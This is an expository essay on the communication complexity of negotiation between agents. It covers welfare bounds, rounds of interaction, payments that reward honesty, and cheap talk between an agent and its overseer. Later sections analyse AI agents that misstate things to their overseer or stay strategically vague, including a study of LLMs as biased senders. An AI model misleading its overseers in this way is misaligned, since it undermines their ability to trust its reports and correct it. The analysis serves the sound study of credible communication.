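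If there are many parties compared with the number of items, they can do better than a single bundle. In a procedure that Nisan and Segal adapt from earlier work, each party names the bundle with the highest value relative to the square root of its size. The party with the highest ratio gets its bundle and leaves, and the others repeat the process with the remaining items. This guarantees 1/√m of the best welfare. With 20 parties and 100 items, that is a tenth instead of a twentieth, for 210 announcements of a bundle and its value. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, gives a factor of about √m as the best that any protocol with polynomial communication can achieve for unrestricted valuations. (Polynomial means that the number of bits grows no faster than some fixed power of m, such as m³.)

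### Goods that do not need each other

Short messages can achieve more if the parties know in advance that their valuations have a certain structure. A valuation is subadditive if two bundles are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values, which excludes complements such as printers and toner. XOS valuations are a narrower class. Each consists of several lists that give every item a value, and a bundle is worth its highest total on any list. A firm that could use its supplies for one of several projects might have such a valuation. Submodular valuations are narrower still and have diminishing returns, so an item never adds more value to a collection than to a part of that collection.

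The table shows the best share of welfare that a polynomial protocol can guarantee. It draws on summaries in *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) and *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025). The exact limit for submodular valuations is still unknown.

| Valuations | Two parties | Many parties |
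|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 50% | about 1/√m |
| Subadditive | 50% | 50% |
| XOS | 75% | 63% |
| Submodular | between 76% and 94% | between 63% and 82% |

The subadditive limit for many parties follows from a small change to the hard cases with n shares. As Roughgarden explains, adding 1 to the value of every non-empty bundle makes each of these values 1 or 2. The valuations are subadditive because 2 is never more than 1 + 1. The best welfare is either 2n or at most n + 1, and telling these cases apart is still hard. No polynomial protocol can therefore guarantee more than (n + 1)/(2n) of the best welfare, a fraction that approaches half as n grows.

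For two parties, that formula gives only 3/4, and for years nobody knew whether a polynomial protocol could achieve it. Ezra and colleagues proved that none can. Guaranteeing more than 1/2 + 6/log2 m of the best welfare takes a number of bits that grows at least as fast as e^√m, even if the protocol is randomized. They also found a polynomial protocol that exceeds half by a margin proportional to 1/log m, so that margin can be improved by at most a constant factor. The parties can get half of the best welfare on average without communicating, by tossing a coin to decide who receives all the items.

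Their proof uses self-dual valuations, for which v(S) and v(complement of S) always add up to the same number ℓ. If both parties have the same valuation, every division of the items has a welfare of ℓ. If their valuations differ in one of k hidden places, some division has a welfare of 2ℓ − 2, almost twice as much when ℓ is large. A protocol that does well in both cases must determine whether two strings of k bits are identical, and k can grow exponentially with m. This proves the bound for deterministic protocols, but randomized ones could compare fingerprints of the strings. Ezra and colleagues therefore add a random item to each of the hidden sets, so that even "equal" valuations differ slightly and fingerprints no longer help.

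These bounds matter only when there are many items. The margin of 6/log2 m falls below one half only above 4,096 items. The bound for protocols that don't use randomness matters with fewer items. It implies that guaranteeing 70% of the best welfare takes at least e^(m/64) bits, which is about 6 million for 1,000 items but only 5 for 100.

With submodular valuations, the last few per cent of welfare take the most communication. In Nisan and Segal's hard cases, a bundle's value rises steadily with its size up to half the items, and is 1 for any larger bundle. Only the values of the half-size bundles are hidden, and they all lie between 1 − 1/m and 1. Even so, coming within a fraction 1/(2m) of the best welfare takes at least C(m, m/2) − 1 bits. For 30 items, this means about 155 million bits to keep the loss below 1.7%. A simple protocol guarantees half of the best welfare by offering the items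 one after another and giving each to the party for which it adds the most value, which takes only 60 numbers for two parties and 30 items.

Adding parties with very simple wishes can make the problem harder. Qiu and colleagues add bidders who want only one particular bundle, which they can state in a short message. With many parties, this lowers the best guarantee from 63% to 50% for XOS valuations and from a half to a third for subadditive ones. In their example, the items form a grid. Each simple bidder wants one whole column, while each XOS bidder wants items from its own row that fall in one of exponentially many small groups of columns. Nearly everyone could be satisfied if the XOS bidders could find a group that suits all of them. Finding it takes too many bits, so the protocol has to leave either the simple bidders or the XOS bidders unsatisfied.

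### When short messages are enough

Parties can find the best division with polynomial communication if their valuations are gross substitutes. A party with such a valuation does not drop an item when only the prices of other items rise. A firm that needs one van and is choosing among several behaves this way. The firm that wants toner only with a printer does not, because a higher printer price can make it give up the toner too.

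With gross substitutes, one price per item is enough to support the best division. An ascending auction can find these prices approximately, but the number of steps grows in proportion to the precision required. Nisan and Segal describe a faster method. A coordinator proposes a price for every item and a target for each party's gain. Any party that could exceed its target names a bundle that would do so, and the coordinator uses the reply to narrow down the possible prices. The number of bits is polynomial in the number of items, parties and digits of precision. For an exact solution, *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) explicitly assumes the related condition that the value of a single bundle can be written in polynomially many bits.

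The saving is large because describing a gross-substitutes valuation can take exponentially many bits, while finding the best division does not. The description can be this long because the number of such valuations is doubly exponential in m, even if all values are whole numbers from 1 to m, as *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) notes.

If all the items are identical, a valuation needs only m numbers, one for each quantity. Finding the exact optimum can require sending all of them, but a close approximation takes far fewer bits. Suppose a firm and a supplier divide a million sheets of paper, and the firm values all of them together at 1. The firm rounds its valuation down to multiples of 0.01 and reports the quantity at which each of the 100 steps occurs. Each quantity takes 20 bits, so the message takes 2,000 bits. The supplier then picks the best division and reports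 it in another 20 bits. The rounding reduces welfare by at most 1% of the optimum, and the whole exchange fits in about 120 tokens at 17 bits each.

Nisan and Segal show that, in general, the number of bits needed for a given precision grows only with the logarithm of m. But a near-perfect deal, guaranteed to lose no more than 1/(4m) of the best welfare, takes at least about m bits, which is a million in this example.

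### Which negotiations are this hard?

Bulk purchases of paper, fuel or computing time resemble the case of identical items, and vans or temporary staff for hire are often close to gross substitutes. Complements can make a negotiation hard. Nisan and Segal mention online procurement and auctions of US spectrum licences as important cases in which the value of one item can depend on the others. A phone company may want licences for neighbouring regions only as a set, and a haulier may take an outward load only if there is a return load.

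Nisan and Segal's argument about dual valuations applies to any list of possible outcomes, so it covers contracts even when there are no goods to divide. A contract with 30 yes-or-no clauses has 2^30 versions, and if each party may value these in any way, finding the best version can take about a billion bits. If the value of each clause doesn't depend on the others, the firm can send 30 numbers and the supplier can reply with 30 bits. The number of clauses therefore matters less than how irregularly they affect one another. The worst case requires preferences that have no short description, and an agent working from a page of instructions is unlikely to have such preferences.

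With few items, an agent could send its complete valuation even without such structure. For 10 items, with 7 bits for the value of each bundle, the valuation takes 7,161 bits, or about 1,900 tokens at the density of ordinary prose. For 20 items, it would take about 2 million tokens, so the agent would have to rely on some regularity in the preferences or accept a suboptimal deal.

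## Does a conversation convey more than a single message?

A reply can save bits by showing the other side what it doesn't need to send. In Chu and Shen's table task, one agent has a 1,024-bit table and the other knows which entry matters. If only the first agent can send messages, it has to send the whole table. If the second can ask first, it can name the entry in 10 bits and get the answer in 1.

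Negotiators rarely know exactly what to ask, but they can still rule out options for each other. Suppose a hire company has 110 vans and 100 firms need one van each. Each firm can use only 11 vans, 10 popular ones that suit every firm and one that suits no other firm. No firm knows which of its 11 vans are the popular ones. The best division serves all 100 firms.

If each firm sends a single message naming a random van from its list, about 9 firms each name the van that suits no other firm. The other 91 compete for the 10 popular vans, so the company serves about 19 firms in total. Suppose the company then announces which vans are taken and allows a second round. The popular vans are almost certainly all taken, so each of the 81 remaining firms has one van left on its list, which it names and gets. Naming one of 110 vans takes 7 bits, so no firm sends more than 14 bits. Listing all 11 vans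 in a single message would take 49 bits.

### Buyers who each want one item

*Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) studies markets of this kind with n buyers and n items. Each buyer wants any one item from a private list, and welfare is the number of buyers who get an item on their list. In each round, all buyers post messages at the same time on a board that everyone can read. After the last round, a planner assigns the items. A protocol's ratio, like distortion in voting, is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare the protocol achieves.

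With one round, in which each buyer names a random item from its list, the ratio is at most about √n. If a million buyers could all be served, this protocol may serve only about a thousand. Somewhat longer messages don't help much. If each buyer may send n^ε bits, for a small positive ε, no one-round protocol has a ratio better than about n^(1/2 − 2ε).

The proof uses a harder version of the example with the vans. There are 2√n popular items, and each buyer's list contains √n of them and one other item, which the buyer cannot tell apart from the popular ones. The popular items can serve only 2√n buyers, so most of the welfare must come from the other items. Even a planner who knew which items were popular would have to learn each buyer's other item from that buyer's message. If short messages often revealed it, two parties could use a few of them to check whether two long lists share an entry.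 Alexander Razborov had proved that this check takes a number of bits proportional to the length of the lists, so short messages must usually fail to reveal the other item.

The ratio falls quickly with more rounds. If every unserved buyer names a random free item from its list in each of k rounds, which takes about log n bits per message, the ratio falls to about n^(1/(k+1)). Consider a buyer who starts with 1,000 acceptable items and is still unserved after three rounds, with only one of those items still free. The shares of its items that stayed free in each round multiply to 1/1,000, so at least one of the three shares is 1/10 or more. The buyer's chance of being served in a round is at least the share that stays free, so in that round its chance was at least 1/10. With only one round, its chance could have been as low as 1 in 1,000.

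Dobzinski and colleagues also describe an auction that comes within a factor of 1 + δ of the best welfare in about (log n)/δ² rounds. In each round, every buyer without an item names one at random from the cheapest on its list. Each named item goes to one of the buyers who named it, its price rises by δ, and any previous holder has to look for another.

Alon, Nisan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction* that buyers with short messages need at least about log log n rounds to reach a constant ratio, meaning one that does not grow with the market. With r rounds and up to n^(1/5^(r+1)) bits per buyer in each round, no protocol has a ratio better than about n^(1/5^(r+1)).

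Their proof hides a small problem inside a larger one. It divides the buyers into groups and gives each group a hidden block of items that could serve all its members. Every buyer also wants some items from many decoy blocks, which are shared by all groups and can serve only a small fraction of the buyers. A single buyer can't tell the hidden block from the decoys, so its first message has to spread a few bits over all of them and reveals almost nothing about the hidden one. After the first round, each group still faces a nearly fresh copy of the smaller problem, with one round fewer to solve it. Repeating the argument uses up all the rounds and leaves a problem that the planner can only guess at. Hiding a problem with n buyers takes n⁵ buyers, so each additional round requires a much larger market, and the bound is therefore only log log n.

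Braverman and Oshman (2017), in *A Rounds vs. Communication Tradeoff for Multi-Party Set Disjointness*, raised the number of rounds known to be necessary from about log log n to about log n/log log n. Alon and colleagues had expected the answer to be log n, but Mehra, Mukhopadhyay and Shah (2026), in *Bipartite Matching with Few Rounds of Demand Queries*, showed that fewer rounds are enough. If buyers repeatedly name random free items, about log n/log log n rounds serve nearly half as many buyers as the best assignment would. For a million buyers, using base 2, log n is about 20, log n/log log n is 4.6 and log log n is 4.3. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't determine whether a market of this size needs 5 rounds or 50.

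The random choices are essential. Mehra and colleagues consider protocols in which each buyer names the first acceptable item in a given order, with about n such questions per round. Without randomness, these protocols need roughly √n rounds to reach a constant ratio, which is about a thousand rounds for a million buyers. Nisan (2019) had already shown in *The Demand Query Model for Bipartite Matching* that deterministic protocols of this kind fail with few rounds, even with almost n² questions per round. Buyers who follow a fixed rule may keep naming the same items. Purchasing agents built on the same language model could have this problem if they all choose in the same way.

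Even when the items' owners send short messages as well as the buyers, at least about log log n rounds are still necessary, as Assadi, Kol and Zhang proved in *Rounds vs Communication Tradeoffs for Maximal Independent Sets* (2022). If the number of rounds is unlimited, two agents who each know part of the buyers' lists can find the exact optimum with about n log² n bits, according to *Nearly Optimal Communication and Query Complexity of Bipartite Matching* (2022), whereas a table of all the lists has n² entries.

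### Buyers who value bundles

Multiple rounds can save far more bits when buyers value bundles of items. For subadditive valuations of m items, a conversation of polynomial length can guarantee half of the best welfare. Dobzinski and colleagues found a one-round protocol with polynomial-length messages that guarantees about 1/m^(1/3) of the best welfare. They also proved that no one-round protocol can guarantee more than about 1/m^(1/4) unless its messages are exponentially long, even if all valuations are XOS. For 10,000 items, these fractions are about 1/22 and 1/10.

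If a single message is used to send a compressed valuation, any description of polynomial length must misstate the value of some bundles by a factor of about √m, which is 100 for 10,000 items. The one-round protocol does better because the planner only has to find a good division, not estimate the value of every bundle. Even for gross-substitutes valuations, where a conversation of polynomially many bits is enough to find the exact optimum, finding it takes exponentially many bits if everyone has to speak at once.

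With k rounds, Dobzinski and colleagues achieve a ratio of about k·m^(1/(k+1)). Assadi (2017), in *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction*, showed that this is close to the best possible. With r rounds and messages of polynomial length, no protocol can estimate the best welfare within a factor smaller than about m^(1/(2r+1))/r. The limit also applies to finding a good division, with a difference of one round, because the parties could use an extra round to report what their shares are worth to them. A constant ratio, or even one that grows only as a power of log m, therefore requires at least about log m/log log m rounds. About log m rounds are enough for a ratio that grows as a power of log m.

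Assadi's proof also hides a smaller problem among decoys, but it lets the blocks of items overlap slightly. The overlap allows exponentially many decoys, so a message of polynomial length cannot cover them all.

### Negotiation by successive deals

Agents can also trade step by step, without a planner who assigns everything at the end. *On the Communication Complexity of Multilateral Trading* (Endriss and Maudet, 2005) treats the number of deals, the number of messages per deal and the richness of the language as separate parts of communication complexity.

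Suppose parties can pay each other and accept a deal only if they gain from it. They can agree on a deal exactly when it raises total welfare, because the winners then gain enough to compensate the losers. Since every deal raises total welfare, the parties never return to an earlier division. If they can propose any possible deal, they stop only at the division with the highest total welfare.

A single deal can take the parties to the best division, but finding that deal may require exponentially many bits. If they instead accept every small improvement, they may pass through every possible division. Three parties can divide 10 items in 3^10 = 59,049 ways, so bargaining could take up to 59,048 deals. Naming a division takes 16 bits, so those deals would need about 945,000 bits before counting prices and replies. One party could send its full valuation in 7,161 bits, at 7 bits per bundle.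 Bargaining in small steps can therefore take far more communication than full disclosure.

A deal between two parties takes at least two messages, a proposal and an acceptance. A deal among k parties needs k − 1 acceptances, and every rejected proposal adds to the number of messages.

A simpler language makes each proposal shorter. If a deal may move only one of the 10 items, naming the item and its new owner takes 5 bits instead of 16. One-item deals are enough to reach the best division if the value of each item doesn't depend on the others. Each item then moves to the party that values it most, which takes at most 10 deals if every item goes there directly, and at most 20 if items pass through other parties first.

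When items are complements, the simpler language can prevent a beneficial deal. Suppose the supplier holds a printer and a toner cartridge and values each at 1, while the firm values the pair at 3 and either item alone at 0. Selling both raises welfare from 2 to 3, but selling only one lowers it to 1. If the agents can't propose the package, they never agree on the first sale, however many rounds they have.

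### Gossip about a few options

A large group of agents may also have to agree on one option, such as a common supplier. If each agent votes only for its favourite, the vote can lead to a very poor choice. *Low Message-Cost Gossip for Welfare-Optimal Decentralized Decision Making* (Sharma and Marbach, 2026) shows that agents can find the best option with equally narrow messages if they exchange them repeatedly.

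In Sharma and Marbach's model, each agent knows what each of K options is worth to itself and uses these values as its initial estimates of the options' welfare per agent. When two agents meet, they exchange estimates only for the L options that each currently rates highest, then update them. L can be as small as 1. Sharma and Marbach prove that, as long as the network of meetings is connected, all agents eventually settle on the option with the highest welfare, with probability 1. This is true even if no agent has that option in its top L at first, a difficulty they call option neglect.

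A small example shows how agents can overcome it. The example assumes that when two agents meet, both replace their estimates with the average of the two, as in standard gossip protocols. Three agents choose among suppliers A, B, C and D, and L is 1. Each agent values a different one of A, B and C at 0.9 and the other two at 0. All three agents value D at 0.6.

| Agent | Estimates for A, B, C, D at the start | After 1 meets 2 | After 1 meets 3 |
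|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.45, 0.45, 0, 0.6 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0, 0.9, 0, 0.6 | 0.45, 0.45, 0, 0.6 | 0.45, 0.45, 0, 0.6 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0.45, 0.6 |

At first, no agent lists D. When agents 1 and 2 meet, they discuss A and B, and both estimates fall to 0.45. D is now at the top of both their lists, though neither has mentioned it. After agent 1 meets agent 3, all three agents prefer D. Averaging never changes the sum of the estimates for an option, so at least one agent always rates the best option at its true average or higher. Discussion lowers the estimates for overrated options towards their averages until the best option ranks highest.

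When L = 1 and any two agents may meet, the amount of communication grows at most in proportion to (D + E)/M. M is the best option's lead over the second best in welfare per agent, D measures how much agents disagree about the value of the best option, and E measures how strongly the other options compete with it at the start. Agents therefore agree faster on a clear winner than on an option that is barely ahead.

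Adding options can even reduce the communication needed. Sharma and Marbach assume that the options' welfare follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few options are far better than the rest, so the best option's lead tends to grow as options are added. They also assume that the variance of agents' valuations of any one option stays the same, so disagreement does not grow with the lead. The communication needed then shrinks in proportion to K^(−2/α), where K is the number of options and a smaller α means a heavier tail. At α = 2, doubling the number of options halves the communication needed.

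This is unlikely to help a firm choosing among suppliers with similar prices, since another similar offer doesn't increase the winner's lead. The protocol also doesn't count the computation each agent needs to work out its own value for all K options, or the log2 K bits needed to name an option, a number that grows with K even though the number of estimates per message stays fixed.

### One report or one offer

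An agent that can send only one message loses least when there are few other parties. According to *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (2020), a single round of simultaneous messages can achieve, on average, three quarters of the best possible welfare for two buyers with a simple kind of XOS valuation. That equals the best guarantee for two XOS buyers in a conversation of polynomial length. The large losses in the one-round results arise because many buyers compete for the same items without knowing it.

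Knowledge about the other parties can partly replace a conversation. Dobzinski and colleagues cite earlier work on buyers whose subadditive valuations are drawn independently from known distributions. If each buyer uses these distributions to choose a separate bid for each item, one round achieves at least half of the best possible welfare on average. The guarantee does not extend to correlated valuations, which are likely when buyers serve the same market.

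The timing of messages also matters. Assadi describes a protocol by Dütting and Kesselheim in which subadditive buyers each speak once, in turn. Its ratio is about log m, whereas simultaneous messages cannot do better than about m^(1/4). An agent with one message to send should therefore send it after hearing from the others, if it can.

If the agent must go first, it can leave more of the choice to the counterparty. A yes-or-no answer to a single offer carries at most 1 bit, but if the agent offers seven packages and the counterparty may take one or none, the reply can carry up to 3 bits. A supplier, for example, can then choose a package that suits its stock and its van without describing either. Similarly, an agent that may send its overseer only one report can benefit from being asked a question first, if the overseer knows what to ask.

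## Do self-interested agents need more bits than honest ones?

Most protocols described so far assume that all parties follow the rules, even when a lie would get them a better deal. Payments can make honesty each party's best choice, but the parties may need to exchange extra bits to work out how much to pay. Without payments or proof, a reader has reason to doubt what a self-interested agent writes, and longer messages do not remove that doubt.

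### Payments that reward honesty

Suppose the firm values the spare pump at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the supplier values it at any number from 0 to 5. Honest agents need only 3 bits to give the pump to the party that values it more. The firm's agent states the firm's valuation in 2 bits, and the supplier's agent names the owner in 1 bit.

No payments can make honesty worthwhile in this protocol. The price can't depend on the valuation the firm's agent states, because the agent would then state whichever valuation wins at the lowest price. It also can't depend on the supplier's valuation, which the supplier's agent never reveals, so the price must be fixed. If it is 2.5 or less, a firm that values the pump at 3 gains by claiming 4 when the supplier values it at 3.5. If it is above 2.5, a firm that values the pump at 2 gains by claiming 1 when the supplier values it at 1.5, because an honest answer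 would force it to buy at a loss.

Fadel and Segal (2009) give this example in *The communication cost of selfishness* and show that every 3-bit protocol for it fails. Five bits are enough. The supplier's agent uses 3 bits to state the lowest valuation at which the firm should get the pump, and that valuation sets the price.

A protocol is ex-post incentive-compatible if neither party can gain by departing from it while the other follows it, even knowing the other's valuation. Fadel and Segal asked how many more bits such a protocol needs than one for honest parties, and called the difference the communication cost of selfishness. They proved that if honest parties need c bits and suitable payments exist, 2^c − 1 bits are enough. The parties can simultaneously state in advance what they would answer at every point of the conversation, which reveals enough to set the payments.

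Self-interested agents usually need only slightly more bits than honest ones if the goal is to maximize total welfare. Once the parties have found the best outcome, each reports how much that outcome is worth to it, and the protocol pays each party the sum of the others' reports. Each party's total gain then equals total welfare, so no party benefits from a worse outcome. With two parties and 7-bit values, the reports add 14 bits.

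However, somebody has to fund these payments, which can be as large as the total welfare. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism avoids a deficit in auctions by charging each party only for the loss it causes the others. One way to find these charges is to solve the allocation problem again without each party in turn. Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, found that verifying the charges takes no extra communication when the auction has one item or each buyer wants only one. In some auctions with several units of each good, no protocol uses much less communication than solving the problem again without each party.

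### When the payment takes more bits than the decision

Fadel and Segal did not know whether ex-post incentives could ever require exponentially more communication. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) and *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation* (Dobzinski and Ron, 2020) independently proved that they can, even with two parties.

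In a version of Rubinstein and colleagues' example, a contract has 1,001 numbered versions. The firm can use only two neighbouring versions, i and i + 1. It either values them almost equally or values version i + 1 more by almost exactly 2^i. The supplier has a private list of 1,000 bits. If bit i is 0, the firm should get version i + 1 whenever it values that version even slightly more than version i. If bit i is 1, the firm should get version i + 1 only if the difference in value is more than 2^i. Honest agents need 13 bits. The firm uses 12 to describe its situation, and the supplier uses 1 to reply.

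To make honesty worthwhile, version i + 1 must cost the firm about the same as version i if bit i is 0, and about 2^i more if bit i is 1. The price difference between the first and last versions is therefore the sum of 2^i over all the bits that are 1, which encodes the whole list. If the parties ran the protocol once for a firm that gets the first version and once for a firm that gets the last, the two prices would reveal all 1,000 bits, so the protocol must take at least 500 bits in the worst case.

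This example needs prices of up to about 2^1000. Rubinstein and colleagues show that if K bits are enough to write down the payments, two self-interested parties need at most K more bits than honest ones. A price below a million dollars takes 27 bits in whole cents, and rounding to the nearest cent leaves a party at most one cent to gain from lying. Self-interest therefore adds little communication when two agents bargain over ordinary sums.

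With three parties, self-interested agents can need exponentially more bits than honest ones, even if the payments take few bits to write down. In Dobzinski and Ron's example, the outcome depends on whether two parties' lists share one particular entry, but the third party's price depends on whether they share any entry at all.

A lottery can often replace the calculation if the parties care only about average payments. Suppose the firm values the pump at 0.8 and wins it from a supplier who values it at 0.6, so the right price is 0.6. The protocol draws a random number between 0 and 0.8 and runs again as if that were the firm's valuation. If the firm would still have won, it pays nothing, and otherwise it pays 0.8. It pays 0.8 three times out of four, so its average payment is 0.6. Dobzinski and Ron show that random payments keep the number of bits polynomial whenever each valuation depends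 on a single number, and in many other cases.

### Counterparties that act against their own interest

A protocol is dominant-strategy incentive-compatible if honesty is each party's best choice whatever the others do. Suppose two agents bid for the pump in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the higher bidder pays the other's bid. X's agent bids first, and Y's agent hears the bid. If Y's agent is honest, X's agent should be too. But Y's agent might bid 9 after hearing 8 and bid 1 after hearing anything else. If X values the pump at 8, its agent should then bid 9 and win at a price of 1. Y gains nothing from its agent's strategy, but a faulty or manipulated AI agent might still follow it.

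Sealed bids solve the problem here, but hiding the agents' messages from each other can eliminate the bits saved by a conversation. Rubinstein and colleagues prove this with an example of two shipments. With 20 items in each shipment, the firm values one set of 10 at 4, the other 10 at 1, and any other set at 0. For every way to split a shipment in half, the supplier values one half at 5 and the other at 0. The firm's agent can name its split of each shipment, without saying which half it prefers, and the supplier's agent then picks a half of each. This exchange takes 36 bits and is ex-post incentive-compatible.

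An irrational supplier could still punish honesty. If the firm's agent names its true splits, the supplier could leave the firm the worse half of each shipment, for a total of 2. If the agent lies about the second shipment, the supplier could leave the firm its favourite half of the first, for a total of 4. The supplier could prevent this by stating its choice for every possible split in advance, which would take 184,756 bits. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that any dominant-strategy protocol for this problem needs a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items.

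### Accepting a worse deal instead

A designer can also save bits by aiming for a less efficient outcome that is easier to make incentive-compatible. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) studies three bidders who each either have subadditive valuations or want only one particular bundle. If the bidders are honest, a protocol with polynomial communication can guarantee half of the best possible welfare, but no deterministic polynomial protocol that is ex-post incentive-compatible can guarantee more than 36.6%.

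The figure comes from a trade-off in setting a price. Suppose two subadditive bidders could get a welfare of c from the items, and a third bidder can buy its bundle at a price p. If the third bidder values the bundle at just over p, it buys, and the remaining items may be almost worthless to the others, which leaves a welfare of about p instead of c. If it values the bundle at just under p, it declines, and the best possible welfare may have been about c + p, but short messages can only guarantee c/2 from the other two. The best compromise is a price of 0.366c, which gives the same share of the best possible welfare in both cases.

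The gap may be much wider in larger auctions. For submodular, XOS and subadditive valuations over m items, the best known deterministic protocols with these incentives guarantee only about √((ln m)/m) of the maximum welfare, or roughly 3% for 10,000 items, while honest parties can get at least half. Nobody has proved that the gap has to be this wide, and randomized protocols do much better.

### When the expert should not know the goal

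Incentives can also require an agent to speak before it knows what its overseer wants. Suppose an overseer wants one of 1,000 results, and only the agent knows which of 1,000 commands produces each. If the agent is honest, the overseer can name the result in 10 bits and the agent can reply with the command in 10 more. But an agent with its own preferences among the commands might name its favourite instead. Payments cannot prevent this if the overseer sees the result only after the exchange is over.

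The overseer can keep its goal secret until the agent has described what every command does. If all goals are equally likely, a lie is no more likely than the truth to lead to the agent's favourite command, so the agent has no reason to lie. The description takes 8,530 bits instead of 10. Fadel and Segal use a similar example, with an expert and a manager, to show that even Bayesian incentive compatibility can exponentially increase the number of bits needed. This weaker condition requires only that honesty be best on average, given what each party believes about the others. They prove that any protocol that meets it for the expert takes nearly as many bits as a full description.

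### Why a biased agent has to be vague

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly affect the sender's payoff and the reader cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much cheap talk can convey when the sender and the reader want somewhat different things.

Suppose an agent knows what share ω of a budget a job needs, and the overseer considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The overseer reads the agent's message and grants a share a. It wants a to equal ω, so its loss is (a − ω)². The agent wants b more than the job needs, so its loss is (a − ω − b)². The overseer knows b.

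Exact reports are not credible in this situation. If the overseer believed the agent's number, the agent would add b to it. If the overseer subtracted b to correct for this, the agent would add 2b.

A vaguer report can be credible because it leaves no room for small exaggerations. Suppose the agent reports only which of N intervals contains ω, and the overseer grants that interval's midpoint. If ω lies on the boundary between two intervals, the agent must like both midpoints equally, or it would misreport when ω is nearby. Its ideal grant, b above the boundary, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints. If the lower interval has length ℓ and the upper one ℓ′, the midpoints are ℓ/2 below the boundary and ℓ′/2 above it, so the halfway point is (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4 above it. This distance must equal b, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one before.

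If the first interval has length ℓ₁, the N intervals have a total length of Nℓ₁ + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), which equals Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b. This total must be 1 and ℓ₁ must be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With b = 1/20, 2N(N − 1)b is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the agent can use at most three. The intervals run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1.

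| Difference in aims, b | Most messages | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 4.5 |
| 0.0001 | 71 | 6.1 |

Crawford and Sobel prove that every equilibrium has this interval form. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. With b = 1/20, the overseer can learn no more about ω from a 10,000-token report than from a choice among three words, unless the report contains something the overseer can check. Even at b = 0.0001, the credible information fits into one token. The overseer may learn even less, because the agent writing nonsense and the overseer ignoring it is always an equilibrium.

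A conversation can convey slightly more than a single message. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) describes a method by Krishna and Morgan for b = 1/10. The agent first says whether ω is above 0.2. If it is, a lottery gives the agent a 5/9 chance to also say whether ω is above 0.4. The risk of losing the lottery discourages the agent from exaggerating at the start. This lowers the overseer's average loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300, about 3%. Such conversations do better than the best single message whenever b is below 1/8.

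Aims usually differ more between counterparties than between an overseer and its own agent. If the supplier's agent always wants the largest possible order, its claims about how much toner the firm needs carry no information. But it may still be credible when it compares products. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products, each worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer, and wants to sell either one. The seller gains nothing by misstating which is better, and telling the buyer this one bit raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

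Language models have so far been more open than the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the sender with b between 0.01 and 0.12. The models mostly reported ω + b, which lets a reader who knows b work out ω exactly. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, their messages averaged 0.82 to 0.96, excluding one model that often broke the required format, whereas the most informative equilibrium would score 0.18 to 0.53. When a prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has, reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, so they could be strategically vague but were not by default. Training that rewards an agent for getting its way might change that.

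### Making claims credible

An agent has a reason to be accurate in repeated dealings, because the other side can compare the agent's past claims with what happened. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reputation and reliable past behaviour among the sources of credibility. Both help less in a one-off deal, or when the overseer never finds out what a job really needed.

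Verifiable statements can remove the limit. Suppose the agent can prove how much a job needs but may also stay silent. If the job needs the whole budget, the agent will prove it. The overseer will then take silence as a sign that the job needs less, so an agent whose job needs the next-largest amount will also want to prove it, and so on down. This fails if the overseer isn't sure that the agent has proof, or if proof is hard to produce.

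Senders can also make a claim more credible by giving up money, even if nobody receives it. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, studies senders who can destroy some of their own money to support a message. This allows equilibria that cheap talk alone does not. Similarly, an agent with a limited number of urgent requests can show that a matter is important by using one.

An overseer can also consult several agents with different biases. If one wants a larger budget and another wants an earlier deadline, the overseer can ask the first about the deadline and the second about the budget. Neither then has a reason to lie, although Wolitzky notes that this can fail when only some combinations of answers are possible. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that a user can do as well as with perfectly aligned advisers if the user's aims are roughly a weighted mix of the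 actual advisers' aims and those advisers compete strategically. Separate advisers who ignore each other may not be enough. In one example, a prosecutor says nothing because the judge would convict anyway, so the judge hears only what suits the defence. Extra advisers can leave the person they advise worse off if proof takes a lot of effort or money to produce, according to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*.

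An agent that commits in advance to a reporting rule may still reveal little. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026), an AI system has the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and a person tries to guess them. The system's goal is to get as many guesses of "yes" as possible. Under the reporting rule that best serves this goal, the person gets at most 1.5 times as many answers right on average as without a report. If the answers are independent, the report doesn't help the person.

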